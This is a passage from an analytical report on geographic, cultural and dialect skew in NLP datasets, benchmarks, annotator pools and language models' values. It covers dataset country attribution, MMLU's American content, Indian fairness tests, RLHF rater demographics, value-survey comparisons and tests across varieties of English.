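Nwatu and colleagues could not establish a country for 9,956 of the 13,462 records, or 74%, even when they accepted indirect evidence. English appears in 70.7% of the records with no country and 49.9% of those with an explicit one, so only about one in seven records that include English has an explicit country. In theory, the three countries' true share of English datasets could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, depending on where the other six-sevenths came from.

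The true share is probably more than half. Researchers who collect data in Ghana have good reason to say so, because the location is part of what makes the dataset new. Those who use American news articles may not think to name the country, just as many authors who studied English did not name the language. The hate speech datasets fit this explanation, since their creators rarely mentioned a country and most of the authors Tonneau's team could locate were American or British. But hate speech is only one task, and Twitter has its own geographical skew.

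Nwatu and colleagues mainly blame poor documentation for the missing countries, but their own checks suggest that the software also missed many. They compared the catalogue with a smaller, hand-compiled collection. The curators of that collection had found an explicit country for 181 of the matching records, but the software had found one for only 87 of these. When the software did name countries, 94.7% of its choices agreed with the curators'.

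The curators had searched for datasets country by country, so their collection favoured papers that mention a country. The random check of 400 papers avoids this bias. Of the 287 that contributed a dataset, reviewers found no supported country for 98, about a third. If the other two-thirds all had at least indirect evidence of a country, many of the 9,956 gaps would be countries the software missed. The software was designed to leave the country blank when the evidence was unclear, which avoids false claims but makes the country data for English very incomplete.

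Human readers could reduce the uncertainty by checking a random sample of a few hundred English papers with no country identified for clues that the software missed, such as the newspapers or websites the text came from. Better documentation standards would help with future datasets but not with most of the existing ones.

### Who makes datasets about whom

Datasets about a country often have no author at an institution there. The table shows how many of the records about each country had at least one author at an institution in that country. It leaves out the few records with no information about the producer.

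| Country | Records about the country | Share with a domestic producer |
|---|---|---|
| China | 364 | 74.7% |
| United States | 620 | 59.7% |
| India | 227 | 53.7% |
| Brazil | 70 | 38.6% |
| Nigeria | 37 | 21.6% |
| Egypt | 55 | 10.9% |

Eight of the 37 records about Nigeria had a Nigerian producer. One of the others is AfriSpeech-Dialog, a collection of English conversations representing Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, whose producer country is recorded as the United States. Of the 62 countries with enough data for a comparison, 39 had domestic producers for less than half of the records about them.

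In a check of 100 records, 96.9% of the producer countries the software listed were correct, and it found 97.7% of those it should have. But affiliations do not show nationality, so the 21.6% figure refers to Nigerian institutions rather than Nigerian researchers.

About 250 of the records about the United States, or 40%, had no American producer. Researchers elsewhere evidently use a good deal of American data, which helps to explain how authorship at the ACL's main conference could shift towards China without a similar shift in the data. American institutions mostly make datasets about other countries. Only 26.5% of their associations are with the United States, while 61.5% of Chinese institutions' associations are with China.

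### American exams as a general test

MMLU, released in 2020, is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. It became one of the most widely used benchmarks for language models, and developers have translated it to test models in other languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined how many of MMLU's questions depend on knowing about a particular place or culture.

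Global MMLU sampled 50 questions from each MMLU subject, 2,850 in total, and used 200 professional and volunteer annotators to label them. At least three people judged whether each question required cultural knowledge, geographical knowledge or familiarity with a dialect. A question received a label if at least half of its annotators chose it. The 792 questions (28%) with at least one label were classed as culturally sensitive.

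The paper's detailed results do not support its introduction's statement that all 28% required knowledge of Western cultures. Of the questions with a cultural label, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 4% South Asian culture. Of those with a geographical label, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. About two-thirds of the 792 questions in the 28% had a geographical label, so roughly 12% of the whole sample required knowledge of North America.

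Many questions in this test of general ability were culturally sensitive. Of the questions on Western culture, 73.9% were about the United States and 8% about Britain. The questions on moral scenarios ask about "moral standards in the US", so a respondent in Delhi has to predict what Americans would think. The culturally sensitive share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science, technology and mathematics.

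The sample gives every subject equal weight, but the two largest subjects in the full test are professional law, which draws on American law, and moral scenarios. The share of culturally sensitive questions in the full test is therefore probably higher than 28%.

Singh and colleagues also found that the culturally sensitive questions affected how models ranked. They tested 14 models in up to 42 languages and compared the rankings on different sets of questions with the ranking on the whole sample. On average, 5.7 models per language changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions, compared with 3.4 on the others. They see this as a distortion caused by relying on translated versions of MMLU.

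The comparison exaggerates the effect of culture. Questions that are not culturally sensitive make up 72% of the sample, so the ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one, while the ranking based on the 792 culturally sensitive questions is more affected by chance. The two sets also cover different subjects. Over half the culturally sensitive questions come from the humanities, while nearly half of the others come from science, technology and mathematics. A model that is good at history but poor at physics would rank differently on the two sets even if neither had anything to do with culture. A fairer test would compare the two kinds of question within the same subject.

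The models also scored higher on the culturally sensitive questions, mainly because they tend to do better in the humanities than in the sciences. But they scored lower on them in a smaller version of the test with equal numbers of each kind. The study shows clearly that MMLU contains a lot of American material, but it is much less clear how much this affects which model scores highest.

### Benchmarks that developers use now

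MMLU is no longer the main way to compare leading models, but other tests of factual knowledge have a similar skew. LAMA, an early test, checked whether models knew facts from Wikidata that also appeared in English Wikipedia. *DLAMA* (2023) examined 26 of LAMA's types of fact about people and places, such as where someone was born, and found that 63.6% of these facts were connected to about 20 Western countries, which have roughly a tenth of the world's people.

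SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, consists of 4,326 short factual questions. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) found that 362 of them (8.4%) concerned the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Colombia accounted for 128 of these, including 117 that asked when a Colombian municipality was founded, all written by a single contributor. Without Colombia, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%.

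A country's total is a poor measure of the quality of its coverage. A model could answer every question about Colombia's municipalities and still be unable to answer any about its courts, food or politics.

The study's other results need more caution. It scored each question for cultural bias on six scales, but its two human raters agreed so poorly on some of them that those scores mean little. Its geographical totals are also inconsistent. For one comparison, it divided the questions into 234 about the Global South excluding Colombia, 2,891 about richer countries and 1,201 about no particular place. These groups add up to 4,326, the total number of questions, even though they should exclude the 128 about Colombia.

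Zahra and colleagues also studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. English accounted for 76.3% of a sample of 600 conversations, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. But the conversations came from an archive released in 2023 and do not show where the English speakers lived.

The skew is stronger in a more recent test, *ListQA* (2026), which asks for facts in the form of lists. North America accounts for 78% of its questions. Models did worst on questions about Africa and Asia, but there are too few of those to affect the overall score much. A model that answered 80% of the North American questions correctly and 40% of the rest would score 71% overall, close to its North American result. *ListQA* acknowledges this problem and recommends rebalancing the questions.

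Many current rankings combine several tests. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives equal weight to coding, science, knowledge work and general ability. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists two tests in the general category. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions and penalises wrong answers, and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 very difficult questions.

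MMLU's science questions rarely depended on where someone lived, so the half of the index devoted to science and coding may have little direct geographical skew. That half therefore also measures little of what a model knows about, for example, Kenyan law. Skew in the knowledge-work tests is harder to judge, because an accounting task could depend on American tax rules without mentioning the United States. Counts by country for AA-Omniscience and the knowledge-work tests would now be more useful than another audit of MMLU.

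Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate Multilingual Index, based on the smaller, balanced version of Global MMLU. A model can therefore lead the main ranking without doing well in languages other than English. The multilingual test still uses MMLU questions, so even its Swahili version covers American subjects.

### Fairness tests and Indian society

Most benchmarks that test whether systems treat social groups equally have focused on gender and race as Western societies understand them. American researchers can use official data linking names to gender and race, which makes these categories easier to test. Most of the fairness researchers in Tint's sample worked in North America or Europe.

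In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), Bhatt, Dev and colleagues studied English-language systems in India. They added caste, an inherited social rank, to the categories in Western tests. They also added region, because people in India often hold stereotypes about people from particular states. Western tests already include religion, but religious groups have different positions in Indian society. Christians, a majority in many Western countries, are 2.3% of India's population.

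The first test used a program that rates how positive or negative a sentence is. The researchers took sentences from Indian news and magazines and changed only the group named in each. For example, "Gujarati people love food" became "Kashmiri people love food". A fair system should give both versions the same score.

The system scored sentences as more negative when they contained "Dalit", a term for people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, or "OBC", an official abbreviation for other disadvantaged castes. A test limited to gender and race would have missed both effects. Among religious terms, "Muslim" and "Hindu" lowered the scores, while "Jain" and "Christian" raised them. Hindus are the majority in India, so bias against minorities does not fully explain the results. The results for regions are less reliable because the researchers had only about ten sentences for each regional term,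 compared with 150 for each caste term and 200 for each religion.

Their second test shows most clearly how an American benchmark can mislead. It measured how strongly two language models associated men's and women's names with different words. The models were Google's multilingual BERT and MuRIL, which has the same design but was trained on more Indian text. MuRIL seemed less biased than BERT when tested with 300 American names such as Mary and John, but testing with 300 Indian names such as Pooja and Rahul showed that it had learned more gender stereotypes. A developer in India who relied on the American names might have chosen MuRIL believing it was fairer.

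This result also complicates the case for more local data. Training on Indian text made MuRIL better at recognising Indian names and at other tasks, but the model also learned Indian prejudices. Better representation in training data can therefore improve a model's accuracy while worsening how it portrays people.

Bhatt and colleagues created a collection of Indian stereotypes because existing collections, such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, might not include the ones that matter in India. They paired groups with words, such as "Bihari" with "labourer" and "Tamilian" with "mathematician", and asked six Indian annotators whether each pair was a widely held stereotype. The more annotators recognised a stereotype, the more often its two words appeared together in Wikipedia and Indian news. MuRIL produced more of these stereotypes than BERT when completing sentences about the groups.

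The collection covers only region and religion. The researchers tried to include caste and gender identity, but the results were unreliable, possibly because the annotators knew too little about the people concerned. Local annotators are not always enough, because six educated Indians may know as little about the lives of Dalits as an American would. The researchers suggest involving marginalised communities directly.

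The models in these tests are old, and current systems may behave differently. But whatever the model, a test cannot detect bias against a group it leaves out. Ideas of fairness also differ between countries. India reserves places in universities and government institutions for disadvantaged castes, tribes and some other groups. A system that ignored caste might pass an American-style test of equal treatment and still conflict with Indian policy.

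## Surveys of whose judgements datasets and models match

Whether a joke is offensive, a request polite or an action acceptable depends on who is judging, whereas Nairobi is a place whoever the annotator is. Most datasets give a single answer even when judgements differ, so their labels reflect some people's judgements and not others'. To find out whose, researchers put the same questions to new groups of people and compare the answers.

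### How a majority vote settles disagreement

In an invented example, ten annotators, seven from group A and three from group B, judge whether three posts are offensive, and each post gets the majority's label.

| Post | Group A: offensive | Group B: offensive | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat of violence | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 | Offensive |
| A joke about group B's accent | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 10 | Not offensive |
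| A joke about group A's religion | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 10 | Offensive |

A system that reproduced all these labels would score 100%. It would agree with most of group A on all three posts, but with most of group B only on the threat. If each group had supplied five annotators, and each group's votes had split in roughly the same proportions as before, the labels for both jokes would flip.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from the ACL's conferences and journal between 2018 and 2025. The papers described a way of settling disagreements for 637 of these tasks. Just over half of those used a majority vote, and only 14 kept the full spread of answers.

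Some disagreement between annotators is noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or understand the same question differently. They studied two sets of chatbot ratings and found that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Developers who do this should check whom they are removing, because if the inconsistent annotators are mostly people working in a second language, the filter will also remove much of that group's opinion.

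### Who the annotators are

Papers rarely give enough detail to show whose opinion the labels represent. The table shows how often Kunilovskaya and colleagues found each detail.

| Detail about annotators | Tasks, 2018–2021 | Tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |

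They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract these details. On a test set of 41 papers, it matched the agreed human answers about as well as two people matched each other. The education figures are on the high side because they include any task whose annotators the paper described as experts. The sample also over-represented papers that mention annotation prominently, so reporting across the whole field may be worse.

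The share of annotation tasks that used crowdworkers, recruited through websites where anyone can sign up for small paid jobs, fell from 47% to 25%. The share that used other specified groups, such as students, experts or hired assistants, rose from 32% to 53%. This shift could make annotators more likely to come from the same places as authors, since a professor in Beijing will probably recruit students in Beijing. Too few papers report annotators' nationalities to check this.

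Crowdwork websites are also geographically skewed. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that most workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk are in the United States and India. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) found that Prolific's workers outside Britain and the United States are mostly in Europe and North America.

Benchmark papers describe their annotators no better. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) covers 29 benchmark papers that used human annotators. Seventeen gave no demographic details, and the four that mentioned a country or region named only the United States, Canada or North America. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gives more detail about the 61 people who compared answers to moral dilemmas. All had degrees, 36 were British or American, 14 were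 Canadian or Australian, and none were Indian.

The people who rate answers for training chatbots have a more direct influence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that 45% of the 21 OpenAI raters who answered a survey were American and 30% were Filipino. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. There were only about 40 raters for the 2022 paper, and 19 answered an accompanying survey about job satisfaction, so 22% may mean about four people.

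In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) describes 53% of this second group as based in South-East Asia, but that figure comes from the survey's question on ethnicity. Chalkidis also notes that OpenAI chose raters partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers about sensitive content and the ranking of answers. Filipino raters who passed this screening and followed OpenAI's guidelines may therefore have applied the company's judgements more than their own. Anthropic's raters in 2022 were all in the United States, 68% were white, and more than 70% had degrees.

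Companies have since disclosed much less. Chalkidis surveyed the documentation for six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, and found few details about how developers chose raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the results. Developers also increasingly use models to judge answers against written principles, which gives more influence to whoever writes the principles. Public rankings are no easier to interpret. Any visitor to Chatbot Arena can vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, so its voters are self-selected.

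### Asking volunteers to label the data again

When a dataset's documentation leaves out the annotators, researchers can still test whose judgement the labels resemble. Santy and colleagues recruited volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in online experiments to learn about themselves. The 1,096 volunteers came from 87 countries and gave 16,299 ratings for two tasks:

- 612 people judged how acceptable 300 actions were, such as "telling a woman what to do". The actions came from a dataset called Social Chemistry.
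- 484 people judged whether 300 statements from a dataset called Dynahate were hate speech.

The researchers averaged each group's ratings for each item, then calculated how closely these averages correlated with the original labels and with the outputs of five models, including GPT-4. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table groups volunteers by where they had lived longest, using the study's cultural regions.

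| Region | Acceptability ratings | Correlation with Social Chemistry | Correlation with GPT-4 | Hate speech ratings | Correlation with Dynahate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 4,025 | 0.70 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 154 | 0.47 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 54 | 0.38 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 387 | 0.40 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 183 | 0.32 |
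| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 116 | 0.34 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 139 | 0.36 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 234 | 0.39 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 65 | 0.39 |

The results for some other groups were:

| Group | Correlation with Social Chemistry | Correlation with Dynahate |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Other native languages | 0.62 | 0.46 |
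| White | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Asian | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Latino | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| College education | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| High school | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| PhD | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Less than high school | 0.56 | 0.37 |

Men and women matched the labels about equally well, while non-binary people matched both datasets and all the models less well. Perspective, Google's tool for detecting abusive comments, went against the general pattern by matching white volunteers less well than any other ethnic group, though its correlation with nearly every group was low.

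Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. But unequal sample sizes could produce much of this pattern. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 acceptability ratings per item, while Latin America supplied fewer than one. An average of 28 opinions is much steadier than a single opinion, and random noise lowers a correlation. A standard formula estimates by how much:

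observed correlation = true correlation × √(k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r))

Here k is the number of ratings per item, and r is the correlation between two members of the same group. Suppose r is 0.4, close to the agreement in many of the study's groups, and the true correlation with the labels is 0.78 for every group. A group with 28 ratings per item would then show a correlation of 0.76, and a group with one rating per item would show 0.49. Latin America's 0.45 could therefore be mostly noise. The Confucian and Baltic groups had high correlations despite few ratings, so the number of ratings cannot explain all the differences, but the order of the regions is very uncertain. The same problem affects education, where the college group was by far the largest.

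The gap between native and non-native speakers is better supported. Non-native speakers gave about seven acceptability ratings per item, for which the formula predicts a correlation of 0.71, but the actual correlation was 0.62. However, some of them may have misunderstood slang or insults rather than held different views.

Santy and colleagues also argue that datasets tend to match their original annotators. Social Chemistry's annotators were largely white American women in their thirties with college degrees. The results for country, ethnicity and education fit this claim, but women matched the labels only slightly better than men (0.74 against 0.73), and volunteers in their thirties matched them less well than those in their twenties (0.66 against 0.74).

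Volunteers also differ from the general population. They had internet access, could read English and were curious enough to take part, and more than three-quarters of the acceptability ratings with a known age came from people aged 30 or under. Egyptians who volunteer to judge English posts probably know American norms better than most Egyptians do, so the true gaps between countries might be wider than the measured ones. Using correlation as the measure could also hide differences, because the correlation would not change if Indian volunteers judged every action more harshly by the same amount.

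### How preferences between chatbots vary

Kirk and colleagues built a dataset called PRISM to study disagreement about chatbots' answers. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They wrote their own opening messages, many about their values or a controversial subject, rated replies from up to four models, and then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

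The models' ranking varied by participants' region. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7b was seven places lower among participants from Asia, Mistral-7b was seven places higher among those from Africa, and PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans. Some of this could be chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings. The ranking also varied by topic. Claude 2 did better when participants could talk about anything, while Zephyr-7b did better when the researchers asked for controversial topics.

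Individuals within these groups differed. Even when participants asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, they preferred different answers. They also disagreed about how much values should matter. On a scale of 0 to 100, they gave accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average importance ratings between 86 and 89. Whether a model reflected their values got an average rating of 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides.

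Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of participants, found each group's favourite model, and checked how the wider population had rated it. Groups of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited other Americans less well than the models chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that scored slightly better with the population as a whole but worse with people who were not white. Much as in the vote on offensive jokes, the average can improve while a minority ends up worse off.

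No model was the favourite of a majority. The model most popular with Americans had a 45% chance of being chosen as favourite when it appeared with three others. The lack of a majority is less striking given that a model with no advantage would win 25% of the time. PRISM is also a limited guide to the world's preferences, because it used representative samples only for Britain and the United States, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

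### Comparing models with international opinion surveys

Opinion surveys offer larger and more representative samples. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used such data to place countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional, religious values to secular, rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security (survival values) to an emphasis on individual autonomy (self-expression values). Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and see which countries its answers resemble.

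*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) summarises three influential early studies. Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that models' opinions represented some countries better than others, even when the prompt asked for a particular country's view. Atari and colleagues (2023) found that a model's answers to psychological tests most resembled those of people in WEIRD societies. Tao and colleagues (2024) used ten questions to place five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and all five were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

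Nguyen and Ahmad repeated Tao's test on 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in the half associated with self-expression. This is a looser result than Tao's. Two small versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave such secular answers that they fell outside the published chart. Most of the models were small or old, although the test included Claude Sonnet 4.6.

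Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, which may have pushed the Chinese models towards Western answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used 259 World Values Survey questions and found that changing the language could significantly steer models towards the opinions of particular countries. For English-language systems, a more useful design would hold the language constant and vary the country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) includes such a comparison, asking GPT-5.4 and three other models to answer in English for Britain, Kenya and the United States.

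### How much the answers depend on the question

The main objection to these studies is that models answer surveys less consistently than people do. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from Durmus's dataset that had answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

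Nguyen and Ahmad found similar instability. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether homosexuality was justifiable, 25 of 29 rewordings produced a different score from the original.

They also compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models, and the noise was greater for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. This is a good reason not to rank models by culture, but it does not undermine the claim that they share a Western lean. If every model gave nearly the same Western answers, even a little noise would exceed the differences between them. A better test of that claim would compare the noise with the differences between countries, as Khan and colleagues did.

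Forced choices can also create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving people in different countries, and reported that it valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries and found that GPT-4o again favoured some of them when it had no neutral option, but chose neutrality every time when it had one. This removes the evidence that GPT-4o openly ranks lives by nationality, though it might still have a bias that appears when it has to choose.

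For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel advice or help with a loss. They collected ordinary replies from 21 models instead of giving them multiple-choice questions. They also showed the requests to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies that reflected different values. To someone grieving, for example, one reply might offer religious comfort and another a secular reminder that healing takes time.

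In all five countries, people's preferences varied widely around a balanced position. In English, nearly all the models' replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. The 41% may be too low, because each person saw only 20 requests and so some of the variation between people was chance, but chance would not push all 21 models in the same direction.

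This lean also limits what companies can learn from their raters. When Zhang and colleagues generated four replies from the same model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. A devout rater in Brazil cannot choose a religious answer if all four are secular, so companies could not capture raters' preferences just by recruiting from more countries.

The criticism therefore undermines claims that a particular model resembles a particular country, but not the finding that models generally lean towards secular values and self-expression, at least when they answer in English. That lean appears in both survey answers and ordinary replies. Its cause is unsettled. Tao and colleagues blamed the training data, but raters, company guidelines and the language of the question could all contribute. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the survey method matters more than the data, but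 their main evidence is weak because the Arabic-focused model they used to test this was one of the two that refused too many questions.

A model that matches national opinion more closely is not always fairer. Two of the ten questions in Tao's test are about whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. In a country where most people say that homosexuality is never justifiable, a model that gave the same answer would match the national average but could treat gay users there badly.

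## Controlled tests across varieties of English and across countries

Controlled tests can show whether a system makes more mistakes for some people than for others, which surveys of models' values cannot do because opinions have no correct answers. Researchers vary one thing, such as the variety of English or the country in a question, and keep the rest as similar as possible. The table compares three common designs.

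| Design | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same content in two varieties of English | Meaning, topic and correct answer | How natural the wording is, if software or a translator wrote one version |
| Natural text from several countries | Language, task and usually the website | Topic, formality, length, place names and the people who label the text |
| The same factual question about different countries | Wording and the source of the correct answer | How easy the answer is to guess and how reliable the statistics are |

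Testing a model on a variety of English is different from testing it on facts about a country. A model may interpret a Kenyan lawyer's standard English correctly and still give wrong answers about Kenyan law.

### How well models predict English from different countries

*Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) compared English tweets from the areas around 927 airports. To keep the topics similar, the researchers built samples containing one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "money", "home" and "school". They collected 86,186 samples from 130 countries, averaging about 3,900 words per sample.

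They then calculated each sample's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and if it gives each 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50, so lower is better.

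The table shows the results for the largest OPT and BLOOM models the researchers tested. Meta built OPT, and an international research group built BLOOM. The scores are standardised, so zero is the average for all samples and 1 means the model's fit was one standard deviation worse than average.

| Country | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| Britain | −0.84 | −0.89 |
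| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| China | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Kenya | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

Both models predicted American tweets best. They did much worse on tweets from India, Malaysia and the Philippines, where English is in everyday use, than on English tweets from China. Neither a country's population nor its income per person explained the pattern, and Dunn and colleagues call it unpredictable.

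Some of the difference may have little to do with varieties of English. The researchers acknowledge that perplexity rises with anything unusual, including local names, so a tweet about a traffic jam in Kuala Lumpur may be harder to predict than a grammatically identical one about Kansas City. Many people in India and Malaysia also mix languages, and an English tweet with a few Hindi or Malay words could have passed the language check. That would fit the finding that average scores varied far more between places in India (a standard deviation of 1.29) than between places in Britain (0.19).

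A model may give a phrase a low probability and still respond to it correctly, so researchers need to test models on tasks as well as on text prediction.

### Dialects made by rule

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) presents software that converts standard American English into 50 other varieties. Its 189 rules come from eWAVE, a database of linguists' records of English grammar around the world. One rule produces sentences such as "It's some food in the fridge", where standard English has "There's". The software always applies a rule if its feature is obligatory in the chosen variety, 60% of the time if the feature is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare.

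The rules change a question's grammar but not its answer, so researchers can turn almost any existing benchmark into a test of another variety. Ziems and colleagues did this for three tasks. The tasks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Variety | Questions about a passage (RoBERTa) | Questions to a database (T5-3b) | Translation into German (NLLB 1.3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
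| Standard American | 81.8 | 75.6 | 42.6 |
| Chicano | 81.5 | 73.4 | 40.6 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 69.3 | 37.5 |
| Urban African American | 76.6 | 66.9 | 34.2 |
| Indian | 76.1 | 66.5 | 29.4 |
| Colloquial Singapore | 68.8 | 64.9 | 25.3 |

The varieties rank in the same order on all three tasks. The differences are largest in translation, where the score for Singapore English is 41% lower than for standard American English.

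Applying many rules to the same sentence can produce English that nobody would write. Speakers of Indian English checked the altered reading-comprehension questions and judged only 66.1% of them fully correct. They rewrote the others or removed the errors. On the corrected questions, RoBERTa scored 77.7 instead of 76.1, so its gap with standard American English fell from 5.7 points to 4.1. Unnatural wording apparently caused more than a quarter of the original gap. Colloquial Singapore English had the largest gap, but no speakers corrected its questions.

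Ziems and colleagues describe scores on the rule-made text as a lower bound on how well a system would do with real speakers. That may not be true, because the rules leave out vocabulary. A question from Mumbai could contain local words that are harder for a model than any of the grammar.

### Natural text from Australia, Britain and India

In *Are you joking, mate?*, the computer scientist Aditya Joshi (2025) uses a mistake of his own to introduce a test of whether models make similar ones. In 2018, when he had recently moved to Australia, an Australian colleague asked him, "How are you going?" Joshi replied, "I am taking a bus", because he thought the question was about transport.

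*BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) argues that text generated by rules misses spelling, vocabulary and cultural context, so it uses Google reviews of places in Australia, Britain and India, and comments from Reddit forums about each country. Annotators labelled each text as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not. The researchers then trained nine models on the labelled examples and tested them on other texts from the same country. The table shows the average F-score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

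| Task | Australia | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Positive or negative, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcastic or not, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The models did worst on Indian English in every task, and the gap was largest for Google reviews. Srirag and colleagues say that the gap was particularly clear for sarcasm, but sarcasm was difficult in all three varieties, and the average score for Indian English was only 0.02 below that for British English.

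Averaging nine models probably exaggerates that gap. One of them, Qwen, scored 0.45 on the reviews across the three countries. A program that called every review positive would score about 0.43, because about three-quarters of the reviews were positive, so Qwen had probably not learned the task at all. The best model, Mistral, averaged 0.91. It must have scored at least 0.73 on Indian reviews, even if it was perfect on Australian and British ones, and that is well above the nine-model average of 0.64.

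The texts also differed in ways that could affect the scores. Indian Reddit comments averaged 27 words and Australian ones 52, so the models had less context for the Indian comments. Some Indian comments mixed English with other languages. Only 13% of the Indian comments were sarcastic, compared with 42% of the Australian ones, so the models had fewer examples of Indian sarcasm to learn from. Each country had a single annotator who labelled all its texts, so careless or unusual labelling could lower that country's score.

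The researchers looked for the cause by examining Mistral's errors. They found 97 dialect features in 90 Indian texts that the model had misclassified, but only nine in 70 Australian texts and seven in 53 British ones. This does not show that the features caused the errors, because the researchers did not count features in the texts that Mistral classified correctly, and the Indian texts in that group might have had just as many.

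Two later studies extend this work. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested seven leading models on language understanding, algorithms, mathematics and logic. The models consistently did worse on questions in other dialects than on questions in standard American English. The researchers discarded translations that were nearly identical to the original, which makes the test harder but probably overstates the problem for people whose everyday questions differ little from standard English. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) turned to the vocabulary that Multi-VALUE omits. It tested Indian and Australian slang, using 377 examples from Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary, and 1,492 synthetic ones.

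### How chatbots reply to different varieties

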